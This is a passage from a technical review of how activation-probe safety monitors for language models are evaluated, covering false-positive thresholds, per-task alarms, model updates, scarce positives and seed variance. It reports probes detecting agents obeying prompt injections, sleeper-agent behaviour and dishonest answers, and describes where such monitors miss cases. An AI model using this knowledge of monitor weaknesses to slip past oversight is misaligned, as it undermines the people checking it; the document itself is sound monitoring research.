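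| LASR | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% / 71.9% | 8.7% / 77.8% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 100 | 0.803 | 0% / 5.3% | 18.7% / 52.6% |
| AgentDojo, average of tokens | 100 | 0.922 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 10.5% |
| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold |

On Models Under Pressure, the false-positive rate was far below the 5% limit. With only 69 negatives, meeting the limit required setting the threshold at the highest score among them, which flags only about 1.4% of negatives on average. Some positives were therefore missed because there were so few negatives. The LASR data had more than five times as many negatives, but the probe still missed 28% of positives at the 5% limit. Gao tried dividing the LASR data in other ways to make more negatives available for setting the threshold, but this did not solve the problem. He concludes that the main problem at 5% is that too many positives and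 negatives have similar scores.

AgentDojo had 38 positive test cases. The probe that averaged over tokens had an AUROC of 0.922 but caught none of them at the 5% false-positive limit, though with only 38 cases its true detection rate could be as high as 9%. The AUROC and the detection rate also aren't directly comparable, because the agent attempted each case ten times and the AUROC measures how well the probe ranks single attempts. A case counts as detected if the probe flags at least one attempt in which the agent carried out the injected instruction. For the last-token probe, Gao reports an AUROC of 0.803 over whole cases, and that probe caught only 2 of the 38.

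At the 10% limit, the last-token probe raised false alarms in 14 of 75 AgentDojo cases (18.7%), and a monitor that combined activations with the text raised them in 15 (20.0%). The last-token threshold was the fifth-highest of 100 scores, so it should have flagged about 5% of cases. If the test cases had come from the same distribution as the cases used to set the threshold, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would have been 0.17%. The two sets evidently differed, even though both came from the same benchmark and Gao had fixed the procedure in advance.

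ST-WebAgentBench had 23 independent negatives for setting the threshold, fewer than the 29 needed for a 10% limit on the false-positive rate. The procedure therefore set no threshold, and the monitor raised no alarms. Reporting this as a false-positive rate of zero would have been misleading.

A method can also meet a limit overall but exceed it on some kinds of task. At the 5% limit, a text-only comparison method raised 2 false alarms in 75 AgentDojo cases (2.7%). Both were in tasks involving the messaging app Slack, where the rate was 14.3%. Neither figure is reliable with so few cases per app. Still, a developer who promises a limit for every kind of task needs the minimum number of negatives for each kind.

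These results do not show that activation probes are useless at low false-positive rates. On Models Under Pressure, with the false-positive rate limited to 5%, adding activations to a text classifier raised the true-positive rate from 37.8% to 64.2%, a gain of 26.4 points (interval 15 to 43). The four tasks are also too different, and the AgentDojo test too small, to estimate how often probes fail in general. Before seeing the results, Gao set a minimum of 40 positive cases for AgentDojo, and labels that test insufficient because it had fewer.

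In another experiment on the LASR data, Gao trained a probe specifically for false-positive rates between 0 and 10%. At the 10% limit, it caught 81.1% of positives, compared with 77.8% for the original probe, and raised fewer false alarms. A developer selecting by AUROC would still have rejected it, because its AUROC was 0.918 and the original's was 0.934. The evidence is weak, since Gao had already seen the test results, and a version trained for the 5% limit did much worse than the original, catching 57.4% of positives instead of 71.9%.

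### False alarms per task

A monitor often checks the same task many times, for example after every step an agent takes. Reviewers then care about the share of harmless tasks that raise at least one alarm. If each check has a false-positive rate of p and the n checks of a task are independent, this share is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a classifier checks each task ten times with a 5% false-positive rate per check, and its errors are independent, a harmless task has a 0.95¹⁰, or 60%, chance of passing every check. The other 40% of harmless tasks raise at least one false alarm. With 20 checks, 64% do.

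Checks on the same task are rarely independent. With ten checks per task and a 5% false-positive rate per check, the share of harmless tasks that set off at least one alarm could be as low as 5%, if a task that sets off one alarm sets off all ten, or as high as 50%, if no task sets off more than one. The rate per task therefore can't be calculated from the rate per check alone, however many single steps are tested.

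In *AgentDecept*, Zhang and colleagues set false-positive rates per turn but counted detection per run, and the runs in their benchmark averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, a 1% rate per turn would mean false alarms in 15% of honest runs of that length, and a 2% rate would mean 28%. At 5% per turn, where the probe caught all 37 false claims, the figure would be 56%. Correlation between turns would lower these figures, but the table above still does not show 100% detection with false alarms in only 5% of honest runs.

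Gao takes the highest score in each harmless task and sets the threshold on these maxima, which automatically accounts for correlation between checks. A false-positive limit of 5% per task then requires 59 independent harmless tasks. With ten independent checks per task, setting the limit per check instead would require a rate of 0.51%, and guaranteeing that rate needs at least 585 independent negatives.

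The maxima have to match how the monitor will run. Gao set his AgentDojo thresholds for ten attempts at the same case, which suits a system that retries tasks but not one that tries once. When he recalculated everything for single attempts, the monitor that combined text and activations caught 2 of 14 positive cases at the 5% limit, compared with 1 of 38 for ten attempts. A system that stops at the first alarm would need another calculation, because stopping prevents the later attempts.

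### When the model changes

Updating the language model can make a previously correct threshold wrong. The probe was trained on the old model's activations, so its scores may shift on the new ones. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking and the AUROC stay the same, but more harmless prompts cross the threshold.

Shire and Kim measured how a probe's false-positive rate changes between versions of public models. They trained a probe on one version, set its threshold for a false-positive rate of 1%, and applied the same probe and threshold to the next version. In 11 of 18 comparisons, the false-positive rate at least doubled or fell by at least half. AUROC changed by no more than 0.006 in any comparison.

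| Update | AUROC | False-positive rate | True-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 0.917 → 0.911 | 1.0% → 15.1% | 40% → 79% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | fell by about 95% | 74% → 37% |

The update in the first row would look like an improvement to anyone who measured only detection. The update in the second row reduced false alarms but also lost half of the monitor's hits, which a developer who counted only false alarms would miss.

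Many of the larger shifts occurred between a base model and its instruction-tuned version, which is a bigger change than most updates to a deployed product. In the other group of nine updates, eight started from later versions and one from a base model, and three of the nine crossed the factor of two. The two groups also differed in their data and in how the models received the prompts, so the difference in counts has no single explanation.

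The repair needs no new labels. The developer keeps the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold, runs them through the new model, and picks the threshold again. In the nine comparisons where the shifts were most common, this brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times the target. Resetting the threshold does not restore detection if the update has made positives and negatives harder to separate, so the developer also has to rescore some labelled positives.

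### Fixed limits or weighted costs?

While developing probes for Gemini, Kramár and colleagues tried a metric with hard cutoffs for the false-positive rate but dropped it as "too confusing due to discontinuities". They used a weighted average of error rates instead.

Detection rates measured at a fixed false-positive limit do jump. With 200 negatives and a limit of 1%, the threshold depends on two or three scores, so one unusual negative can move it past many positives. A pass mark adds another jump. At a 1% limit, a probe with 10 false alarms in 1,000 negatives passes and one with 11 fails, although the standard error is about three false alarms. When a developer compares hundreds of candidate probes, these jumps can determine which one is selected.

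A weighted score avoids a hard limit by giving each kind of error a cost. Suppose one caught positive is worth k false alarms. The value of a monitor per message, in units of caught positives, is then

net benefit = p·TPR − (1 − p)·FPR / k,

where p is again the prevalence. The next table applies the formula to the sleeper-agent probe for 100,000 messages with 100 positives.

| One hit is worth | 0.1% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
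|---|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 15.6 | −10.4 | −402.7 |
| 100 false alarms | 24.6 | 79.5 | 46.9 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 25.5 | 88.5 | 91.8 |

The best of the three thresholds is different in every row. A negative value means the monitor does more harm than good. No fixed limit, including 1%, is right for all developers.

*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) recommends choosing a metric based on the decision it will support. Net benefit suits a developer who decides on each message separately and knows how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm. If reviewers can check a fixed number of messages, K, the paper recommends the precision or recall among the K messages with the highest scores. Many safety teams are in this position, and they can base their limit on false alarms on the number of reviewers, without estimating the harm from a missed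 attack.

To use weighted costs, the developer has to estimate the prevalence of attacks and choose a weight for a missed attack, and both numbers may be wrong by a factor of ten. A good weighted score can also hide a false-positive rate that users would not accept. The developer still needs many negatives, because by the rule of three, a probe with no false alarms in 300 negatives could still have a false-positive rate of 1%. If one hit is worth 100 false alarms, that rate would cancel the value of about 10 hits per 100,000 messages, and the measured score would not include this loss.

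The smoother weighted score seems better for choosing between candidate probes during development. Published results are more useful if they give true-positive rates at several false-positive rates, as long as the test set has enough negatives for each. Readers can use these rates to calculate a weighted score with their own error weights and prevalence, but they can't recover the two rates from a single weighted score.

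## What happens when a probe is trained on few positive examples?

Training a probe on too few positive examples makes the probe itself worse, which is a separate problem from the imprecise scores caused by having too few positives in the test set. A developer can, for example, train on 10 positives and 1,750 negatives and then test on equal numbers of each.

When a probe is trained on few positive examples and many negative ones, the imbalance mostly shifts all its scores by the same amount, which the developer can correct with simple arithmetic. The small number of positives is a separate problem, because it allows only a rough estimate of how positives differ from negatives, and reweighting the data can't fix that.

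### Imbalance shifts the intercept

In the formula for a logistic regression probe, z = w·x + b, the weights w determine how the probe ranks examples. The constant b, known as the intercept, moves every z up or down together. Training fits z to the log-odds that an example is positive, and by Bayes' theorem those log-odds have two parts:

log-odds = ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)) + ln(p / (1 − p)).

Here f₁(x) and f₀(x) are the densities of the activations x among positives and among negatives, and p is the share of positives in the training data. Only the second part depends on p, and it is the same for every example. If the first part is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, changing the class ratio changes b but not w.

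With 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, ln(10/1,750) is −5.16, so the intercept b is 5.16 lower than after training on equal numbers of each. This lowers the z of the toy example in the first section from 0.8 to −4.36, and its score from 0.69 to 0.013. At a threshold of 0.5 the probe would flag almost nothing, but its AUROC would be unchanged. At a threshold of 0.0057, the share of positives in the training data, it would flag exactly the examples that a probe trained on equal numbers flags at 0.5.

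In practice the weights change somewhat too, because a weighted sum rarely fits the log-odds perfectly and the best fit depends on where most of the training examples lie. Estimating the weights from only ten positives is a bigger problem. For example, a simple probe's direction might be the average of the positives minus the average of the negatives. If an activation has variance v within each class, its entry in that difference has a sampling variance of v/m + v/n for m positives and n negatives.

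| Positives | Negatives | Variance of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.200 v |
| 10 | 1,750 | 0.101 v |
| 20 | 20 | 0.100 v |
| 100 | 100 | 0.020 v |
| 100 | 1,750 | 0.011 v |

Adding 1,740 negatives to the first training set helps about as much as adding ten positives and ten negatives. With ten positives, the variance can't fall below 0.1 v, however many negatives the developer adds. With 100 positives, extra negatives still nearly halve the variance, but it is much smaller to begin with. Logistic regression may gain more from negatives than this calculation suggests, because they also show which activations vary widely among harmless texts and are therefore poor evidence of harm.

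### Class weights, duplicates and discarded negatives

Class weights multiply each example's loss by a factor that depends on its class. The "balanced" setting in the Python library scikit-learn gives both classes the same total weight, so each of the 10 positives counts as much as 175 negatives. This raises the intercept by ln 175, or 5.16, which cancels the shift.

Training on 175 copies of each positive example has the same effect as giving each one a weight of 175. The total loss is the same, so logistic regression with the same penalty learns the same probe. The developer has to split the data before making the copies, so that copies of one example don't end up in both the training and test sets.

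Discarding all but ten negatives also corrects the intercept and speeds up training. But it loses information, and the result depends on which ten negatives happen to remain.

| Training data | Total weight, positives : negatives | Intercept compared with balanced data | Different negatives used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 : 1,750 | −5.16 | 1,750 |
| Class weights or duplicated positives | equal | 0 | 1,750 |
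| Discarded negatives | 10 : 10 | 0 | 10 |

None of these methods adds a new positive, and they can raise AUROC only if they happen to improve the direction.

Class weights also magnify some label errors. A harmless text wrongly labelled as positive counts as much as 175 negatives. A positive wrongly labelled as negative does less damage in training. If nobody has reviewed the 1,750 negatives and 1% of them are really positives, there are about 17 hidden positives. That is more than the ten known ones, but they make up only 1% of the negatives' total weight.

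### Correcting the intercept for a new prevalence

A developer who knows the prevalence in real use can adjust the intercept without retraining:

new b = b + ln(p_use / (1 − p_use)) − ln(p_train / (1 − p_train)).

p_train is the share of positives after any weighting, so it is 0.5 for a probe with balanced class weights. If 1% of real traffic is positive, the correction is ln(1/99), or −4.60. The toy example's z falls from 0.8 to −3.80 and its score from 0.69 to 0.022. A message that looked more likely harmful than not on balanced data has a 2.2% chance of being harmful in real traffic.

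The correction doesn't change which messages are flagged if the developer sets the threshold by scoring harmless examples, as in the previous section, because adding a constant to every z moves the threshold by the same amount. It matters when someone reads the scores as probabilities, for instance to weigh hits against false alarms. If one hit is worth k false alarms, the monitor should flag every message whose probability of being positive exceeds 1/(k + 1). With k = 100, that cutoff is 1.0%, so the monitor should flag the toy example at 2.2%.

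The formula assumes that the scores were correct probabilities for the training mix of positives and negatives, and that each class looks the same in real use as in training. A probe that separates its few training examples perfectly tends to give scores that are too extreme, and shifting the intercept doesn't fix that. The probes of McKenzie and colleagues mostly underestimated how many conversations were high-stakes, but the error was much larger on some datasets than on others, so no single shift would have corrected it on all of them.

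### A handful of positives against thousands of negatives

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether a developer with very few positives should keep all the negatives. They first presented the work at a workshop of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025, and used two tasks:

- **Spam.** Probes on Gemma-2-9B had to recognise spam in a collection of emails called Enron-Spam. The imbalanced training sets had 1,750 negatives. A second test used text messages (SMS) instead of emails.
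- **Honesty.** Probes on Llama-3.3-70B had to recognise dishonest answers in MASK, a benchmark that first asks a model a neutral question to establish what it believes and then pressures it to answer otherwise, for example by claiming that the user's boss believes something false. These training sets had 340 negatives.

The study compared 13 kinds of probe. Twelve combined one of four ways of pooling tokens with one of three classifiers: a linear probe, a classifier that compares each example with the average positive and the average negative, and a linear probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder. (A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites activations as a list of mostly zero values, each of which ideally stands for one concept.) The thirteenth was an attention probe. Every probe was trained with ten seeds, each of which reshuffled the data into new training and test sets. The test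 sets had equal numbers of positives and negatives, which suits AUROC but doesn't show how low precision would be in real traffic.

The table shows the average change from training on all the negatives instead of equal numbers of negatives and positives. It covers the five kinds of probe with the highest AUROC when trained on 1 to 10 positives. Recall is measured at a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Test data | AUROC, 1–10 positives | Recall, 1–10 positives | AUROC, 50–150 positives | Recall, 50–150 positives |
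|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | +0.045 | +0.093 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | +0.055 | +0.034 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | +0.012 | −0.031 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

The AUROC gains nearly disappeared at 50 to 150 positives, as expected from the variance calculation. The recall gain on the honesty task remained, so the extra negatives may still help there at the threshold that matters. On text messages, using all the negatives lowered recall in both ranges, possibly because the extra negatives were all emails from one collection and helped the probe separate spam from ordinary emails of that kind rather than from harmless messages in general.

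Some of the gain may come from weaker regularisation rather than from the extra negatives. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept scikit-learn's regularisation setting fixed for the linear probes. That setting fixes the size of the penalty relative to the summed loss, which grows with the number of examples. With ten positives, the imbalanced set has 1,760 examples and the balanced one has 20, so the penalty was effectively 88 times weaker for the imbalanced set. They also ran a version that chose the setting by cross-validation, but the validation examples came from a separate pool that they didn't count towards the number of positives, and a developer with only three positives wouldn't have that pool.

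Attention probes were an exception to the general pattern: they had lower AUROCs with all the negatives and often reached high recall with balanced data. Tyagi and Heimersheim mention class weights only for the linear and sparse-autoencoder probes, where weighting the loss worked better than drawing positives more often. If the attention probes were trained without class weights, the 1,750 negatives would have dominated their training.

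### Are these probes reliable?

The workshop version has the same abstract but a more cautious title, *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*. The experiments support keeping the negatives when training with fewer than about ten positives, but they give less support to the claim that the resulting probes are reliable.

A reliable probe would have to work with whichever few positives the developer happens to have. With a single positive in training, the seed determines which email that is, and some emails will be much less typical of spam than others. The paper's text gives average gains over ten seeds, but not the AUROC the probes reached or the spread between seeds. An average gain of 0.045 could mean that every seed improved by that amount, or that nine seeds stayed the same and one rose from 0.50 to 0.95. In the second case, the extra negatives would be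 valuable protection against an unlucky choice of positive, and the balanced probes would have been unreliable even though the average doesn't show it.

The spam task is also easy, as Tyagi and Heimersheim acknowledge. They kept only emails that Gemma classified correctly when asked directly whether they were spam, to test whether a probe can find information the model already has. That is a sensible test for detecting intentional deception, but it means that asking Gemma would have given the right answer for every email in the filtered test set. Success on these emails is weak evidence that a probe would work on subtler behaviour or in cases where the model is uncertain.

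Probes on larger Qwen3 models often needed fewer positive examples, but the trend was uneven. On text messages, probes on the 1.7-billion-parameter model did better than those on the 4-billion-parameter model.

### Do other kinds of probe need fewer positives?

If ten positives are too few to estimate thousands of weights, a representation that captures the concept in a few numbers might help. Sparse autoencoders are meant to provide one. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on 113 datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they selected the method with the best validation AUROC from five ordinary methods, repeated the selection with sparse-autoencoder probes added, and compared the test AUROCs of the two selected methods.

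One study varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and, in another experiment, the share of positives from 5% to 95%. Adding sparse-autoencoder probes did not meaningfully improve average performance at any setting. With ample balanced data, plain logistic regression was most often the best method.

With very small training sets, most methods had a perfect AUROC on the validation data, so the choice between them depended on a tie-break rule that favoured the sparse autoencoders. A developer with so few examples has almost no evidence for preferring one kind of probe over another.

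The imbalance experiment doesn't settle whether extra negatives help at 1 to 10 positives. Its lowest share of positives was 5%, whereas 10 positives among 1,760 emails is 0.6%. Kantamneni and colleagues also gave the test set the same ratio as the training set, so the two ratios changed together. A test set of 100 examples with 5% positives has only five positives, and an AUROC of 0.90 on it has a standard error of 0.09 by Hanley and McNeil's formula. Much of this noise averages out over 113 datasets, but results for single datasets at the extreme ratios could be far from the true values.

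Changing the language model's input may help more than changing the probe. Tillman and Mossing found that adding a question about the unwanted property to the end of the text improved probes, particularly when training data were scarce or the test data differed from the training data.

### Synthetic positives

Developers can also ask a language model to write more positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim gave GPT-4o-mini between 1 and 10 real spam emails and asked for new ones in batches of up to five. They included everything generated so far in each request and rejected batches that contained exact duplicates.

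Doubling the number of positives worked best according to the paper's text, with average gains of 0.026 in AUROC and 0.104 in recall, but a figure caption gives tripling as best. Both can be true, because the text averages over the five best kinds of probe and the caption over all 13. The paper reports no measure of spread, so the best amount can't be narrowed further than two to three times the original number. Performance fell at 10 or 20 times, especially when there were very few real emails to start from. This effect varied by kind of probe. Probes on sparse-autoencoder outputs kept improving, while those that compare a text with the class averages got much worse.

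Tyagi and Heimersheim say that doubling the dataset with generated emails helped roughly as much as having twice as many real ones. If that is right, a generated email would be about as useful as a real one. That is believable for spam, a familiar kind of text that GPT-4o-mini can imitate well. Even so, they found that some of the generated emails were very similar to each other. They doubt that the method would work for a new kind of misbehaviour, which a language model may be unable to imitate with much variety.

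McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes entirely on synthetic data, about 8,000 texts written by GPT-4o. They varied the topic, user's role, tone, language and length in their prompts, and removed examples that a simple word-based classifier could identify too easily. This variety may be why thousands of synthetic examples were useful there, while 20 imitations of each spam email did harm, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

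In a summary of the work, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that further training on 32 labelled real examples from the target domain raised these probes' mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that 256 examples raised it above 0.97. Half of the added examples were high-stakes, so the set of 32 contained 16 positives. The developers started from the probe trained on synthetic data and continued training it on the new examples alone. This worked better than training a probe only on the real examples, even with 256 of them, and slightly better than mixing both kinds of data from the start, with five copies of each real example.

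The exact size of the improvement is uncertain. The experiment covered only the four datasets with examples set aside for development, but 0.91 is also the probes' average over all six test datasets. On the development examples, the paper reports a score above 0.95 for its attention probe before any training on real data. If the 0.91 includes the other two datasets, one of which was unusually hard for the probes, part of the gain comes from comparing different test data.

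These experiments also tested something different from the spam experiments, because the probes had already learned from thousands of synthetic positives and the real examples adapted them to a new domain. Positives were not scarce either, since the developers could draw equal numbers of both classes from labelled data. At a prevalence of 0.1%, finding 16 positives in randomly chosen traffic would require labelling about 16,000 messages, and finding 128 would require about 128,000. Labelling only the messages that an existing probe scores highly is much faster, but it mostly finds positives of the kind the probe can already detect.

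## How much do results vary between random seeds?

In Tyagi and Heimersheim's spam experiments, the seed determined which emails went into the training set and which into the test set. In other studies, it sets only the probe's initial random weights. Both kinds of study can report a "standard deviation over seeds", but the figures are not comparable, so readers need to know what the seed controlled.

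### What a seed can change

A seed can control any of the following:

- The probe's starting weights.
- The order of the training examples. Many programs update the weights after each small batch, so a different order leads to somewhat different weights.
- The split into training, validation and test sets, or into cross-validation folds.
- The subsample of positives used for training.
- Generated data. If a language model writes extra positives, or if labels depend on sampled answers, another seed gives other texts or other labels.

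Variation in generated labels is easy to overlook because retraining a probe on the same labels doesn't reveal it. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained probes to find the step at which a failed mathematical solution became impossible to rescue. To label the steps, they had the language model continue from a given step 4 to 16 times and counted how many continuations reached the right answer. If each continuation from a step has a 20% chance of success, four continuations will all fail 41% of the time.

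Most programs use one seed for several of these choices at once. To find out which choices matter, the developer has to change one and hold the others fixed. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier et al., 2021), an earlier study of machine learning in general, did this for five deep-learning tasks. Resampling the data caused the most variation, about as much as a binomial calculation predicts from the size of the test set. Starting weights caused considerably less.

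### When starting weights matter

A logistic regression probe with a penalty on large weights ends up with the same weights from every starting point, because the penalised loss curves upwards in every direction. If two different sets of weights both had the lowest possible loss, the weights halfway between them would have a lower loss, which is impossible.

Seed variance in such a probe therefore comes from the data. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used penalised logistic regression to detect whether an answer was correct, and its seeds controlled the train/test split and the cross-validation folds. If a penalised probe gives different results across seeds while the data stay fixed, the solver probably stopped too early.

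Without the penalty, the argument fails when some weights separate the training examples perfectly. Doubling those weights lowers the loss further, so no set of weights minimizes it, and the result depends on where training starts and when it stops.

*Encoded but Not Decoded* (Lu, Wang and Huang, 2026) trains probes to predict who does the leaving in sentences such as "John promised Mary to leave" (John) and "John told Mary to leave" (Mary). The dataset has 48 sentences in three languages. Each probe trains on 47 of them and is tested on the remaining one, and 48 repetitions give one accuracy figure. The split is not random, so it does not depend on the seed. The probes are logistic regressions without a penalty, and training stops after 100 passes through the data.

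On Google's Gemma-4 E4B, training probes with three different seeds gave accuracies of 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625, or 29, 23 and 30 correct answers out of 48. The seed can only have changed the starting weights and perhaps the order of the examples. The probes have thousands of weights, and 47 training sentences can't determine them all. The trained weights therefore partly depend on their random starting values, which affects the probe's answer on a new sentence.

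Multilayer and attention probes can depend on their starting weights even with a penalty and unlimited training time.

### Combining seed variance with test-set error

Suppose a developer trains the same kind of probe with S seeds, tests all the probes on one test set and reports the mean score. The variance of that mean is

variance = σ²_test + σ²_seed / S,

where σ_test is the standard deviation from drawing the test examples and σ_seed is the standard deviation between seeds. Only the second term shrinks with more seeds, because every probe faces the same test examples. If these happen to be easy, all S scores are too high.

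Take σ_test = 0.04, slightly less than for an AUROC of 0.90 on 27 positives and 27 negatives, and σ_seed = 0.015.

| Seeds | Standard error from seeds alone | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.041 |
| 20 | 0.003 | 0.040 |

A paper that reports five seeds and an error of ±0.007 would understate the total uncertainty almost sixfold. Doubling the test set would lower the total to 0.032 even with a single seed. Adding more seeds on the original test set could not lower it that far.

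With a large test set, variation between seeds can exceed the sampling error from the test set. In *SPANUQ*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a probe with about 25 million weights that marks individual claims in an answer and estimates how uncertain the language model is about each. The test set has 2,000 answers containing about 31,000 claims, roughly 15% of them positive. For Qwen3-14B, the AUROC had a standard deviation of 0.007 over five seeds. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a test-set standard error of about 0.0025, although the true figure is higher because claims from the same answer are related. Here, additional seeds would probably improve the estimate more than additional test examples would.

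The formula doesn't measure how much a new training set would change the result, because all S probes were trained on the same examples. It also doesn't account for label errors, differences between the test set and real use, or any bias from choosing the layer or threshold on the same data.

It also applies only if every seed uses the same test set. If the seed changes the test examples, the spread between runs already includes test-set error, so adding σ²_test would count that error twice.

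When a developer deploys one particular probe, the relevant score is that probe's own, with its confidence interval from the test set. The mean over seeds describes the training procedure. Seed variance matters when retraining the probe or comparing designs.

### Standard deviation, standard error and range

Papers often print "±" without saying what it stands for. For the three Gemma runs, with a mean accuracy of 0.569, it could be any of these:

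| Measure | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.146 | gap between the best and the worst run |
| Standard deviation | 0.079 | typical distance of one run from the mean |
| Standard error | 0.046 | typical error of the three-run mean, from seeds alone |

The standard deviation indicates how far the next run's score might be from the mean. The standard error indicates how precisely the runs estimate the mean. It shrinks as seeds are added, whereas the range grows. If scores are normally distributed, the range averages 1.7 standard deviations for three seeds, 3.1 for ten and 5.0 for 100, so ranges from different numbers of seeds are not comparable.

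Lu and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.064 for these runs, but it should be 0.079. They divided the sum of squared distances from the mean by the number of runs, 3, but estimating the variation among all possible seeds requires dividing by one less, 2. The Python library NumPy divides by the number of runs by default, which makes the standard deviation 18% too low for three seeds and 11% too low for five.

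A larger problem is that an estimate of the spread from only a few runs is very imprecise. The next table was calculated on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. The second column gives the 95% interval for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the measured standard deviation. The third column gives the half-width of the 95% interval for the mean over all seeds, in measured standard deviations.

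| Seeds | True standard deviation | Interval for the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 times | ±2.48 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 times | ±1.24 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 times | ±0.72 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 times | ±0.47 |
| 100 | 0.88 to 1.2 times | ±0.20 |

For the Gemma probes, the true standard deviation across seeds could be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.50. The upper end is uninformative because 0.50 is the largest standard deviation possible for a score between 0 and 1.

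Lu and colleagues' probes on Llama-3.2-1B Instruct scored exactly 0.625 with all three seeds, but this standard deviation of 0.000 doesn't show that the seed has no effect. Accuracy was measured on 48 sentences, so it can only change in steps of 0.021, which hides small differences. The three probes may also have misclassified different sentences.

### Seed results in four studies

None of these studies tested a safety classifier, but all of them trained probes on a language model's activations.

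| Study | What the seed changed | Seeds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues | starting weights, perhaps data order | 3 | accuracy deviation of 0.000 to 0.064, as printed |
| Zhang and colleagues | training randomness, with a fixed test set | 5 | AUROC deviation of 0.005 to 0.017 |
| Cho and colleagues | splits and folds | 3 | AUROC deviation below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models, about 0.20 on other datasets for two |
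| Subhnil and colleagues, 4B model | training randomness, with a fixed split | 5 for each of two loss weightings | no run beat a simple rule |

The deviations in the table don't show which probes are more stable, because the seeds changed different things for different probes. Whether a deviation is large also depends on the claim the result is meant to support.

Lu and colleagues compare their probes with a method that reads the answer from the same activations through the language model's own output layer. They report that the best probe did at least as well as this method on every model. On Gemma-4 E4B, which they treat as a special case because of its architecture, both scored 0.604, but the probe's score comes from one seed. The probe's highest three-seed average at any layer is 0.569, which is below the output layer's score. On the base version of Qwen3-0.6B, the probe averaged 0.924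 over three seeds and the output layer scored 0.708, a gap far larger than the reported deviation across seeds of 0.020.

SPANUQ's seed deviations are small, but so are some of the improvements reported for parts of the probe. Adding a second pass that refines the first estimates raised the AUROC on Qwen3-14B from 0.933 to 0.939. If a single run has a standard deviation of 0.007, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of 0.010, so a gain of 0.006 could easily be chance. The three added components together raised the AUROC from 0.907 to 0.939, a gain of about three standard deviations, which is much harder to explain by chance.

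The SPANUQ paper's main results use seed 42, which gave an AUROC above the five-seed mean for all five language models. On Mistral-7B, seed 42 gave 0.908, against a mean of 0.884. Using the mean reduces SPANUQ's lead over a simpler neural-network probe from 0.045 to 0.021, though the seed table doesn't include the simpler probe. Seed 42 was the default throughout the project, so the developers may have tuned the settings to suit it.

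Zhang and colleagues also argue that the spread across settings, such as the learning rate, is more informative than the spread across seeds, which they say mostly reflects noise from the starting weights. But the two are hard to separate. On Qwen3-14B, the middle half of the tested configurations spanned 0.018 in AUROC on the validation data, and seed noise with a standard deviation of 0.007 would by itself produce a span of about 0.009, half as much.

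Subhnil and colleagues used a small transformer as a probe to find the fatal step in failed solutions, and compared it with a rule that guesses the step from the solution's length alone. At 4B, none of the probe's ten runs beat the rule on the same 2,289 failed solutions, so an unlucky seed is unlikely to explain the result. However, the runs are not independent tests, because they share the same test examples and noisy labels.

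Averaging the five probes' outputs, rather than their scores, gave a better classifier. This ensemble beat the length rule with one loss weighting, and the interval for the difference excluded zero, but with the other weighting the interval included zero. Seed noise apparently obscured some useful information in each probe.

The 8B experiment used a different probe, and each seed had its own set of held-out problems. The probe scored below the length rule on all five seeds. The spread of its scores would combine test-set error with seed variance, so it isn't comparable with the spread at 4B.

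### Why seeds matter more on new data

Cho and colleagues' probes varied little between seeds on data like their training data. On other datasets, the standard deviation across seeds rose to about 0.20 for Mistral-7B and Gemma-2B. Cho and colleagues suggest a mismatch between dataset and model as a possible cause.

A more specific explanation is that the direction separating correct from incorrect answers can differ between datasets. Cho and colleagues found that the directions for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and HaluEval, a set of true and invented answers, were almost at right angles, with an absolute cosine of 0.08.

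Suppose the positives and the negatives form two round clouds of equal size in activation space, and the best direction has an AUROC of 0.96. Turning a probe 10 degrees away from that direction leaves its AUROC at 0.96 after rounding. A probe at right angles to the best direction has an AUROC of 0.50, and turning it by 10 degrees raises this to 0.62 or lowers it to 0.38, depending on which way it turns. A change too small to notice on familiar data can therefore make a probe better or worse than chance on new data.

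Lu and colleagues' results fit this explanation. They retested probes on Qwen3-14B after removing from the training data every sentence that shared the test sentence's main verb. The standard deviation over three seeds rose in eight of ten comparisons, in one case from 0.05 to 0.13. Three seeds are too few to make any single comparison reliable, but the direction is fairly consistent.

A standard deviation of 0.20 across seeds also weakens conclusions about transfer between datasets. With three seeds, the 95% interval for the mean extends 0.50 to either side, which covers almost every possible AUROC. Cho and colleagues report that Mistral-7B probes trained on TruthfulQA averaged 0.394 on three other datasets, and that training on several datasets raised this to 0.806. It is unclear which of these averages the 0.20 applies to. If it applies to both, the gain is uncertain despite its size.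 Similar gains on other models make it more plausible that training on several datasets helps.

### Resplitting the same data

A developer with one small dataset may split it at random many times, train and test a probe on each split, and average the scores so that the result depends less on one lucky split. But the usual standard error, the standard deviation of the scores divided by the square root of the number of splits, is too small because the splits share examples. With 80% of the data in training, on average two training sets share 80% of their examples and two test sets share 20%.

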